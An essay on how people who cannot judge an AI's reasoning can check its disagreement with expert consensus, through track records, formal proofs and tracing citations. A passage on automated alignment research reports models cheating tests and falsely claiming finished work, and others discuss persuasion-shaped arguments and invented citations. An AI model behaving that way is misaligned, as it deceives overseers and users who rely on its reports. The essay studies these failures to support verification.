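# How to check an AI's disagreement with expert consensus when no one can judge its reasoning

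## When an AI says the experts are wrong

Expert consensus is the position that most qualified specialists in a field hold on a question. A dissent is an AI system's considered answer that contradicts that consensus. Language models sometimes also contradict it through slips, such as a wrong number or a reference that does not exist, but these do not count as dissents. The checker is the person or institution, such as a patient, hospital, regulator or court, that must decide whether to act on a dissent without being able to judge its reasoning directly.

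People who do not understand a technical claim usually ask a specialist. That works badly when an AI disagrees with the experts, because the specialists are one side of the dispute. They may reject the AI's argument because it is wrong, or because the AI reasons better than they do and they cannot follow a correct argument. It is hard for someone who cannot judge the argument to tell which has happened.

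Expert agreement also varies in strength. Dellsén's *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* defines a consensus as a position where all or nearly all members of a group hold the same or a very similar attitude to a claim, as when 96% of them are more than 90% confident of it. Dissent from such a position needs stronger support than dissent from a view held by six in ten specialists.

In this invented case, treatment guidelines recommend a heart drug because, according to the cardiologists who wrote them, it cuts deaths within five years from 100 to 80 in every 1,000 patients. A health service asks an AI model to review the evidence, and the model's answer is that the drug prevents no deaths. If the service stops prescribing the drug and the model is wrong, 20 more patients in every 1,000 will die within five years. If the service keeps prescribing it and the model is right, it pays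 for a drug that exposes patients to side effects and saves nobody. No one on its staff can tell whether the model is right by reading its analysis.

In mathematics, AI systems have already overturned long-standing conjectures. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the news as a shock to the mathematical world. That October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). The hypothesis, a working assumption of computer science, is roughly that the time needed to solve certain logical puzzles grows exponentially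 with their size, whatever the method. A proof often takes far less work to check than to find, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but the health service has no proof to check.

At least one leading developer wants its models to disagree with experts when the evidence supports it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, says Claude's confidence should follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also says Claude should "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". When Claude disagrees, it may share evidence and give well-reasoned arguments but may not exploit psychological weaknesses, and it should be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks with so many people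 at once. These passages describe what Anthropic wants, so a checker can't use them to tell whether Claude has good reason for a particular disagreement.

### Judging the argument and verifying the conclusion

Judging an argument means following it and assessing each step. For the heart drug, this would mean reading the trials that the model cites, checking its statistics and deciding whether the conclusion follows. The health service could instead verify the conclusion, which means finding out in some other way whether it is true. It could give the drug to a randomly chosen half of a large group of patients and count the deaths in both halves, and the people counting would not need to assess the model's statistics.

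Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, uses a solar eclipse to illustrate how a novice can become able to check an expert's claim. In 2000, only people with special training could say whether an eclipse would occur in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone in the street there will be able to tell. Goldman calls a statement esoteric when a novice cannot establish whether it is true and exoteric when a novice can, and points out that the same statement can change from esoteric to exoteric over time. Similarly, someone who had no idea what was wrong with an air conditioner can tell after a repair that it now runs.

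Some conclusions, though, stay esoteric for decades or forever. A model may also be right by luck. The heart drug either prevents deaths or it doesn't, so a coin toss would give the right answer half the time. Goldman notes that a lucky guess is a much less plausible explanation when a question has a great many possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will help a patient. By that standard, a model that correctly gave the size of the drug's effect in each group of patients would deserve more credit than one that correctly said only that the drug prevents no deaths.

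### How laypeople choose between experts

A checker who cannot judge the argument or yet verify the conclusion can still try to judge how reliable the speakers are. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a critique of Goldman's approach, describes the same choice between assessing the issue oneself and assessing the reliability of those who testify. It accepts that the first option is extremely unpromising, since the experts have the advantage of training.

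Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, doubts that laypeople can do much to assess the speakers either. They can spot the more obvious quacks, and they can discount an expert who is biased or acting in bad faith. Otherwise they can rank experts only by asking other experts, and when the best experts disagree they must suspend belief or choose on an admittedly nonrational basis. Goldman replies that a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons for a claim may still have reasons to think one expert's case is better than another's. These could come from five sources: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (people or bodies that rate experts, such as those that award degrees and licences), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

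Goldman was writing about human experts. When an AI model disagrees with nearly all of them, some of these sources lose most of their value.

Arguments probably lose the most value as evidence when the expert is an AI. In Goldman's terms, a hearer gains direct justification from an argument by becoming justified in believing both its premises and that they support the conclusion, which the checker cannot do. The hearer can gain indirect justification from how the experts perform in debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, the hearer may infer that the first knows more, without knowing whether any single rebuttal is sound. Goldman treats speed and smoothness as far weaker signs, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses display both. A language model replies quickly and smoothly on whichever side of a question a user assigns it, so these signs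 are almost no evidence of what it knows. Even an unanswered rebuttal is weaker evidence from a model than from a person, because a model can nearly always produce something that looks like a rebuttal.

A simple head count goes against the model by definition. How much the count should weigh is another matter, and Goldman works it out with probabilities. Let H be the claim that the heart drug saves lives, and let X and Y stand for the beliefs of two cardiologists that H is true. Their agreement supports H to the extent that it is more probable if H is true than if H is false, and this ratio splits into two factors:

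P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The right-hand factor is what the second opinion adds. As an invented example, suppose a cardiologist accepts 90% of such claims when they are true and 30% when they are false. One opinion then multiplies the odds on H by 3, and two independent opinions multiply them by 9. If the second cardiologist adopts the first one's view, the right-hand factor is 1, and the two opinions together multiply the odds by only 3. The factor is also 1 if the second cardiologist follows the first 80% of the time, whether the first is right or wrong.

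Ten runs of one model that all reject the drug therapy count for little more than one run, because they share the same training. Similarly, if a thousand cardiologists took their view from one guideline committee, the checker has roughly one independent opinion for each committee member who formed their own. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that, other things being equal, agreement among experts is a more reliable guide to truth when they judge independently of one another.

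Outsiders can seldom observe how independently specialists think, but Dellsén's paper on disagreement suggests an indirect sign of it, which is whether they disagree on neighbouring questions. Groups that agree on an unjustified theory probably reach agreement too easily, so they would tend to agree on those questions too. If cardiologists disagree about the right dose and which patients benefit, but still agree that the drug saves lives, the checker has some extra reason to trust them on that point. Other evidence can outweigh this reason. Strictly, their disagreement supports the claim that the evidence justifies the consensus, which is slightly weaker than the claim that the consensus is true.

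Credentials are another form of agreement with experts. Examiners pass trainees who have mastered the methods and accept the propositions that the examiners consider fundamental. An AI model's closest equivalent to a diploma is its score on benchmarks, which are standard tests with answer keys usually written by people in the field. A model loses marks for disagreeing with the key even when the model is right. Keys can also contain ordinary mistakes. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports on a preprint in which Yale researchers and colleagues re-graded six widely used physics tests. Of 250 model answers that had been marked wrong, only 12 were physics errors by the model. Leading models' scores had been as low as 30%, and rose to as high as 94% after the researchers fixed the flawed questions. The flaws were things like ambiguous definitions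 and incorrect references, so the result isn't evidence that the models were right to dispute accepted physics. But it does mean that a low score is a poor reason to dismiss a model's dissent. A high score is also of limited use, because it mostly reflects performance on questions that the field regards as settled.

Interests and biases are still worth checking. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. The health service can find out who paid for the heart drug trials without understanding any cardiology. A model receives no consulting fees, but the company that trained it has products to sell, and its training may have favoured answers that users like. Goldman worries more about a bias shared across a whole discipline,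 because agreement from more of its members then adds very little evidence. A model that learned from that discipline's papers may have the same bias.

Of the evidence a novice can use to judge an expert, a track record carries over best from human experts to AI. Goldman thinks it may be the novice's best source even among humans, because a novice can see that someone was repeatedly right about matters that were esoteric at the time. Human track records are usually hard to get, since a juror, for example, cannot go out and collect an expert witness's past record. A model's record is easier to get because a checker can ask it hundreds of questions and keep the answers. Those questions need to include cases where the model disagrees with the textbooks, because being nearly always right when it agrees with them is very little evidence that it is right when it doesn't. There must also be an agreed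 way to mark the answers. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath's point that genuine experts are easiest to identify where an independent and largely uncontroversial check shows who is getting things right. McGrath finds no such check for morality, but claims about a drug can be checked by counting deaths.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google, 2026) also argues that trust in AI systems should rest on properties people can verify. It names demonstrable competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour.

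### Specialists depend on trust too

The checker must take the AI's view of the heart drug on trust, but Hardwig's account of how research works suggests that the cardiologists rely on trust too. His main example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and roughly 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places divided up the analysis, measuring 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that the result might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

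Hardwig concludes that experts are experts partly because they so often act as laypeople within their own field. Scientists do not normally repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something about it seems fishy. A cardiologist who rejects the model's answer may therefore be vouching for trials that other people ran and statistics that other people computed. A large and sincere consensus can rest on a mistake in that earlier work, and a model able to compare every paper on the drug might find the mistake. But the model, like the cardiologist, relies on published figures it has not verified. Hardwig holds that a sound chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence, so a checker can ask either side where its chain ends.

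### Four explanations of a dissent

If the model maintains its answer, it may have reasoned better than the cardiologists, for example by noticing that the whole benefit comes from one trial in which the untreated patients were sicker from the start. It may have made a plain error, such as taking "no statistically significant difference" in a small trial as proof of no difference. It may have reasoned competently from bad sources, because its training text included retracted studies or material from a campaign against the drug. Or training may have shaped the argument to persuade. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people can rate a convincing but false answer highly, so this can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

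The model's answer looks much the same under all four explanations, with a clear, confident argument and references. More than one explanation can also apply, as when a persuasive style hides a plain error. The checker therefore needs tests that give different results under different explanations, and no single test distinguishes all four.

Asking the model again in different words may catch a careless error, but it will do little about a bad source, because the model would rely on that source each time. Looking up the cited trials reveals retractions and misread tables, but it can miss an argument designed to persuade, which may cite only genuine trials and omit those that count against it. An opponent with a reason to look for the missing trials is a better test for that. Forecasts of trials still under way most directly test whether the model reasons better than the cardiologists. A model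 that dissents for bad reasons may well guess the outcome of one trial correctly, but it is unlikely to beat the cardiologists' forecasts across twenty trials.

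## Sorting claims by how hard they are to check

Some claims that contradict expert consensus are much harder to check than others. A pharmacist can find out in a minute whether a journal has retracted a trial, while running a new trial takes years and thousands of patients. Some claims can't be checked by looking something up or running an experiment. Before choosing a test, the checker should ask how anyone could find out whether the claim is true, how long that would take and how certain the answer would be.

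### When checking is easier than producing

Computer scientists have made precise the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding it. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution showing that the answer is yes. CeSIA's *Oversight*, a textbook chapter on supervising AI systems, gives Sudoku as an example. Filling in the grid takes a lot of trial and error, but anyone can check that a completed grid repeats no digit in any row, column or box. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that a computer can check their solutions quickly but can't solve them quickly.

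For problems in NP, only yes answers are guaranteed to have a quick check. A completed grid shows that a puzzle has a solution, but there may be no equally short way to show that a puzzle has none. Some of an AI's dissents are harder to check than others for a similar reason. A model that claims one heart drug trial counted some deaths twice can cite the page, but a model that claims none of the trials has a serious flaw has no comparable evidence to cite.

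Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, extends the principle beyond computer science. People can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and can choose between smartphones they could never build. A programmer who is told which line contains a bug, and which input triggers it, can confirm the bug far more easily than find it. Leike allows for exceptions in cryptography, where encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, but thinks the principle holds for academic research, including AI safety research. If so, a dissent should be easier to check than to produce, since it is usually a piece of research. But Leike's examples all have a visible result, such as a score or a program that crashes, and the analysis of the heart drug has none. Asked about harder cases, Leike was unsure whether anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies are good.

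Leike also describes a way to measure whether people can check a given kind of work. Someone plants a flaw in a real answer, and reviewers see either the original or the flawed version, chosen at random. The health service could do this with old drug reviews. If its statisticians miss most of the planted flaws, their approval of the model's analysis is weak evidence that it is right. Catching most of them would be encouraging, but planted flaws may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes by itself.

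### Wentworth's counterexample

The alignment researcher John Wentworth offered a counterexample to the principle, in which producing something is easy but checking it is impossible. Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever, is easy, since one that prints a single word and stops will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. Suppose a program D always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a program P that runs D on P's own code and does the opposite, looping forever if D's answer is "halts" and stopping if D's answer is "runs forever". D would be wrong about P, so no such D can exist.

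One reply is that the example compares two different jobs, because the producer has to write only one program, of their own choosing, while the checker has to handle every possible program. Checking that the one-word program halts doesn't require a general method.

Another reply is that the checker can reject whatever is hard to check. Someone who asks for a program that halts, and gets one they can't understand, can ask for a simpler one or insist on a proof that it halts. Similarly, a customer who orders a pile of sand more than six inches high, and gets one that is barely higher, can ask for more sand instead of finding a better ruler.

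Rejecting doubtful programs works less well against a producer who is trying to deceive the checker, because that producer would supply a program that seems certain to halt but doesn't. Computer security has the same problem, because an attacker needs only one hole and so the defender has to look everywhere. Supporters of the principle answer that a second AI can look for holes and that people can easily confirm any it points out. But finding and fixing some holes does not show that none remain.

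The health service can send the model's analysis back and ask for a shorter version that states each step separately and gives a source for every figure. If the model cannot supply this, the service has a reason to doubt the model. But some true claims have no version that is easy to check. If only a five-year trial can settle whether the drug saves lives, rewriting the analysis will not produce the answer sooner. Rejecting the dissent also leaves the current guideline in force, so patients keep taking a drug that may do nothing for them.

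### Models are probably better at what people can check

Some tasks take about as long to check as to do. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers. Others take far longer to check than to do. It takes a few seconds to propose that people should eat only bison and broccoli, and years to find out whether the diet is good for them.

Wei's verifier's law says that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily solutions to the task can be verified. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, they can check one in seconds, they can check many at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and it can rank solutions from better to worse. For the heart drug, agreement is easy because everyone agrees on what a death is. But checks are slow and hard to run in bulk, since each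 one needs thousands of patients and several years. They also track the drug's real effect less closely, because chance differences between groups of patients add noise.

The law is a rule of thumb, and Wei does not measure the proportion. Its main support is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and nearly all popular benchmarks have the first four properties. If the law is even roughly right, a checker should be careful about trusting a model's dissent because of its successes on questions that are easier to check. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematics problems with known answers, but they have far fewer settled questions about which drugs prevent deaths. The model may therefore be weakest on the dissents that are hardest to check, and a checker needs separate evidence that its skill carries over to them.

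People can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and a good set of test cases lets a programmer check code without reading it. Similarly, a national register that records every patient's prescriptions and date of death makes claims about drugs easier to check. The register is expensive to build, but researchers can then use it to examine many claims.

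### Computer-checked proofs

A checker who doesn't understand the argument can do best in mathematics. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians mostly use a system called Lean for formal proofs. A person or an AI model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and a fairly small program, the kernel, checks every step. The kernel rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, regardless of who wrote the proof or how clever it is.

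Until recently, formal verification was too slow for everyday use. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains that mathematicians with a subscription to a leading AI model can now formally verify their own papers.

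The largest test so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the number of problems attempted at about 4,000. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error broke the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. By 10 October OpenAI had repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did.

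Lean code can still mislead someone who reads only the announcement. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) lists questions to ask about it, starting with whether the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, forgetting that Lean counts 0 as one. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well formed, though no valid proof of it exists. The opposite mistake, adding a condition that no number can meet, is more dangerous because it makes the statement trivially true, and the kernel will accept a proof of it.

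Xena Project counts 290 OpenAI theorems as having Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers has a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not described the code as proving the main results. Even an expert may struggle to compare a paper's theorem with its Lean version when the definitions are long. The company Axiom has formalised a famous theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, and the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines.

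The remaining questions are whether the code compiles, whether it relies only on accepted axioms and whether a second kernel also accepts the proof. The axioms matter because an author can add assumptions, even the theorem itself. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports on a website that applied all four questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files prove.

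Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which is that repeatedly halving a whole number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, always leads to 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel accepted the disproof because of a missing check. A week-old version of an independently written kernel also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean now comes with four additional kernels. A false theorem would have to get past all of them, and one has a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that the set theory used in that proof is consistent.

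A Lean proof may also differ from the argument in the paper it accompanies. An AI translating a written proof into Lean may change its meaning to get something that the kernel accepts. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Such a mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to build on the written argument, but less to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, because any valid proof of the right statement is enough.

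### Mathematical results that experts did not expect

Some solutions to open problems contradict expert opinion. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture did. The AI Track's *OpenAI Model Disproves Unit Distance Problem, Overturning 80-Year Assumption* reports that many mathematicians had believed the conjecture for nearly 80 years. Erdős had arranged n points in a grid with roughly n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs at distance one, where c is a constant. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that it does so for every arrangement. For infinitely many values of n, the model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero, so their exponent stays at least δ above 1.

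Mathematicians settled the matter by checking the proof. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) gives a shorter version that people have verified and somewhat generalised. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, OpenAI published a proof that mathematicians had rewritten and did not release the model's original output. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a paper about a system that runs many AI agents on one problem, adds some independent support. It reports that the system reached the same central idea using a Google model with no internet access. Agreement between two companies' models is better evidence than a second run of one model, but people no longer needed that evidence once they had verified the proof.

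Specialists can also be wrong about what is provable. One of OpenAI's October papers proves that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, and the Riemann hypothesis (RH) is that all the ones that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who called the new theorem a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". It was easy to check that the formal theorem was the intended one, because its statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function. In November Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how mathematicians rechecked it with the formally verified kernel.

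These cases are encouraging, but the heart drug case is different. Mathematicians knew that Erdős's conjecture was unproven, so accepting the disproof meant giving up a guess. The cardiologists' position rests on trials, and no proof-checking kernel can verify that a trial's patients were comparable.

### Questions on which people judge badly

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A task is crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task has no clear evaluation criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement of them is "systematically flawed", such as deciding what a set of experiments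 implies about a system that nobody can test directly.

Experts have made bad judgements of this kind for long periods. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence, and gave the idea up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue that science usually recovers because researchers keep testing and revising their ideas, and that this works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. But a checker who has to act this year cannot wait for this correction.

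The paper gives five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot than errors in human research. First, if developers reward work that human judges approve of, they train away the mistakes the judges notice and leave the rest. Second, models make mistakes people would not think to look for. For instance, a model might write a test for hidden scheming and name the file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Third, models share weights and training data, so the same mistake can turn up in many pieces of work that look separate. Fourth, models can produce more work than reviewers have time to read properly. Fifth, a model may rely on concepts or patterns that no human can follow, in which case a reviewer has no way to find the error.

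Bowkis and colleagues write about AI systems that do AI safety research, and they report no experiment comparing how often reviewers catch human and AI errors. They cite developers' tests of models from the first half of 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models sometimes present failed work as successful, but the developers caught these cases. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and they warn about harder tasks, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

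At least four of the five reasons could apply to a drug review. Suppose the model's report on the heart drug is 300 pages long and covers 60 trials. The reviewers may be short of time, and the report may contain one mistaken assumption that affects how it treats all 60 trials. They would have to find that assumption before they could see that the 60 findings are not independent.

Even good human judgement can become the wrong standard. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* gives the example of chess. In 1970 grandmasters could have graded a chess program by rating its moves. By the late 1990s this was failing, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won. People could still measure progress by having programs play each other, but medicine has no equivalent of winning a game. If a model marks a cancer on a scan where no radiologist can see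 one, the radiologists will count it as a false alarm. They could learn that the model was right if someone followed the patient for a year. Treatment advice is harder to check, because doctors who reject it never see what would have happened if they had followed it. As long as every eligible patient takes the heart drug, the health service will not learn how many would have died without it.

### Placing a dissent on the scale

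The table sorts six types of dissent by what it takes to check them. All the examples except the unit distance conjecture are invented, and the costs and delays are rough estimates.

| Type of dissent | Example | Cost of checking | Delay | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The unit distance conjecture is false | Low if a formal proof exists: computer time, and an expert to read the statement | Hours to weeks | Very high, if the formal statement is the intended one |
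| Code | A trusted dosing program gives wrong doses for patients under 40 kg | Low: run it on such patients' data | Minutes to days | Very high that this fault exists, much lower that there are no others |
| Short-run forecast | Flu admissions will peak in January, when epidemiologists expect March | Low: record the forecast and wait | Weeks to months | High about the outcome, low about the reasoning until there are many forecasts |
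| Treatment effect | **The heart drug prevents no deaths** | Very high: a trial with thousands of patients | Five years or more | Fairly high, within a margin of error |
| Historical cause | A port declined because its harbour silted up, and plague had little to do with it | Moderate: archives and excavation | Months to decades | Usually low, because nobody can rerun the past |
| Conceptual claim | Two disorders that psychiatrists treat as distinct are really one | Low to discuss, but no test would settle it | No clear end | Low, because experts disagree about what would count as an answer |

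A dissent can move between rows depending on what it implies. The claim about the port becomes easier to check if it implies that a layer of silt lies under the old quay, because someone can dig there. The claim about the two disorders becomes a treatment claim if it implies that one drug should work for both. A checker can ask the model for implications like these.

Testing the heart drug would be expensive, but the result would be informative. With about 4,300 patients in each half of a trial, the margin of error would be roughly 13 deaths per 1,000. If both halves had the same death rate, the service could rule out the benefit the cardiologists believe in, 20 lives per 1,000, but not a benefit of five.

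Parts of the dissent are much easier to check. Suppose the model's argument is that the whole benefit comes from one trial, that the untreated patients in that trial were sicker from the start, and that the drug therefore prevents no deaths. A statistician can test the first step in a day by repeating the combined analysis without that trial. The second takes even less time, because trial reports normally include a table of patients' health at enrolment. If either step is wrong, the service can reject this argument without paying for a new trial. If both are right, the cardiologists have lost their main evidence that the drug works, but the service still doesn't know that the drug fails.

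## Tracing the argument to primary evidence

Primary evidence is the original data, trial, document or observation on which a claim finally rests. Tracing an argument means following each of its claims back to that evidence. For the heart drug, this would probably take days and need little knowledge of cardiology. A checker can do it in six steps:

1. Have the model split its case into separate claims.
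2. Mark the key claims, meaning those whose falsity would bring down the whole argument.
3. Attach to each claim a primary source and the exact passage, table or dataset.
4. Check that the source exists, supports the claim and can bear the weight the argument puts on it.
5. Rerun the calculations from the data.
6. Search for evidence that the model left out.

### Splitting the argument into claims

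Splitting an argument into separate claims makes a bad number harder to overlook. *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), which describes a system for answering financial questions, warns that an unsupported figure can go unnoticed in a well-supported narrative. Splitting also separates facts from interpretations. For example, in "More untreated patients died because they were sicker at enrolment", a table can confirm that the untreated patients were sicker, but not that this is why more of them died.

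AI models are good at splitting text into separate claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of its authors read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the original, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages, five of them slight changes of meaning. A slight change matters if it turns "fewer deaths among men" into "fewer deaths", so someone should compare the list of claims with the original. Both studies looked only at what the answers stated, so the health service should also ask the model which assumptions it left unstated.

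To find the key claims, the service can suppose that each claim is false and ask whether the conclusion still follows. It shouldn't leave this to the model that wrote the argument, which may label a weak but essential claim as a side point. Suppose the drug guideline rests on six trials, one of them much larger than the others. The model's case then has four key claims:

| Key claim | Where to check it |
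|---|---|
| These six trials are the only relevant ones | Registers of clinical trials and a new literature search |
| In the five smaller trials, treated and untreated patients died at nearly the same rate | The death counts in the five trial reports |
| In the largest trial, the untreated patients were sicker from the start | The table of patients' health at enrolment |
| That difference explains why more of them died | No single source |

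The claim about the smaller trials consists of five claims, one about the death counts in each trial. Adding the claim about health at enrolment gives six key claims, each with a source. Suppose the model's report makes 34 other sourced claims, about topics such as doses and side effects, for a total of 40.

### Finding the source and the passage

The model should copy the passage that supports each claim, because summaries can introduce errors. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three "deep research" systems, in which several AI agents search the web, take notes and write a report with citations. In the two systems that copied snippets from web pages, about 4% and 6% of the snippets had lost important context. The agents that turned search results into notes made mistakes in 47% to 71% of the sentences sampled, by adding unsupported content or mishandling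 citations. An AI model did the grading and matched human labels only 76% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between the error rates for copying and note-taking is very wide.

Next, someone has to confirm that the source exists. Early language models were notorious for inventing references. In 2023 a judge sanctioned a New York attorney for filing a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had made up. Recent models still invent references in some conditions. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 10% to 98%, depending on the model. For the five models first released in 2026, 35% of responses were fabricated and 32% were right in every detail. Responses often listed invented co-authors alongside a real first author.

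Agents with access to databases do much better. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave agents ten biomedical search tools and found that only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations did not lead to a real paper. Web links are less reliable. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that between 3% and 13% of the links cited by ten older models and agents had probably never existed. When they gave three models a tool that tests links, the share of broken links fell below 1%.

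The service should use software for this check, because experts often miss invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 of them in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, where three to five researchers had reviewed each paper. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a study in The Lancet that found 4,046 fabricated citations in 2,810 biomedical papers. The service should therefore trace a claim to the trial report itself, not just to a review article that cites the trial, and check that the journal has not retracted the report.

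### Checking that the source supports the claim

A real source may have nothing to do with the claim it is cited for. One of Jeong's agents wrote that a Covid vaccine remained about 91% effective, and gave the database number of an eye study that never mentions vaccines. The figure was roughly right, so a bad citation does not prove that a claim is false. Among citations that led to a real paper, one AI judge classified 15.9% as not supporting the claim, and another classified 10.6% that way.

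A 2023 audit of AI search engines found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences, according to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026). Later systems have become good at finding relevant pages, but less so at reporting what is on them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 leading commercial models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to relevant pages, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The scoring may have made the models look worse than they were, because it counted a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it.

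More searching made the citations less accurate. The share of GPT-5.4's cited claims that passed the check fell from 79% with at most two tool calls, such as searches, to 17% with up to 150. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 80% to 58%. A long list of references therefore doesn't show that a model has read them carefully.

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, have similar problems. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected these summaries for about 3,500 health questions in September 2026. The cited pages supported an estimated 57% of the statements that had citations. Of all statements, 21% were factual claims with no citation.

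Newer models still overstate what papers show, but they can catch most of these errors when asked to check each paper separately. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked recent OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied certain research questions. On 40 questions taken from newly accepted papers, the models claimed 43 times that an earlier paper answered or nearly answered the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When Zyskind had the same models check each paper separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims. In a larger test with constructed questions, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones.

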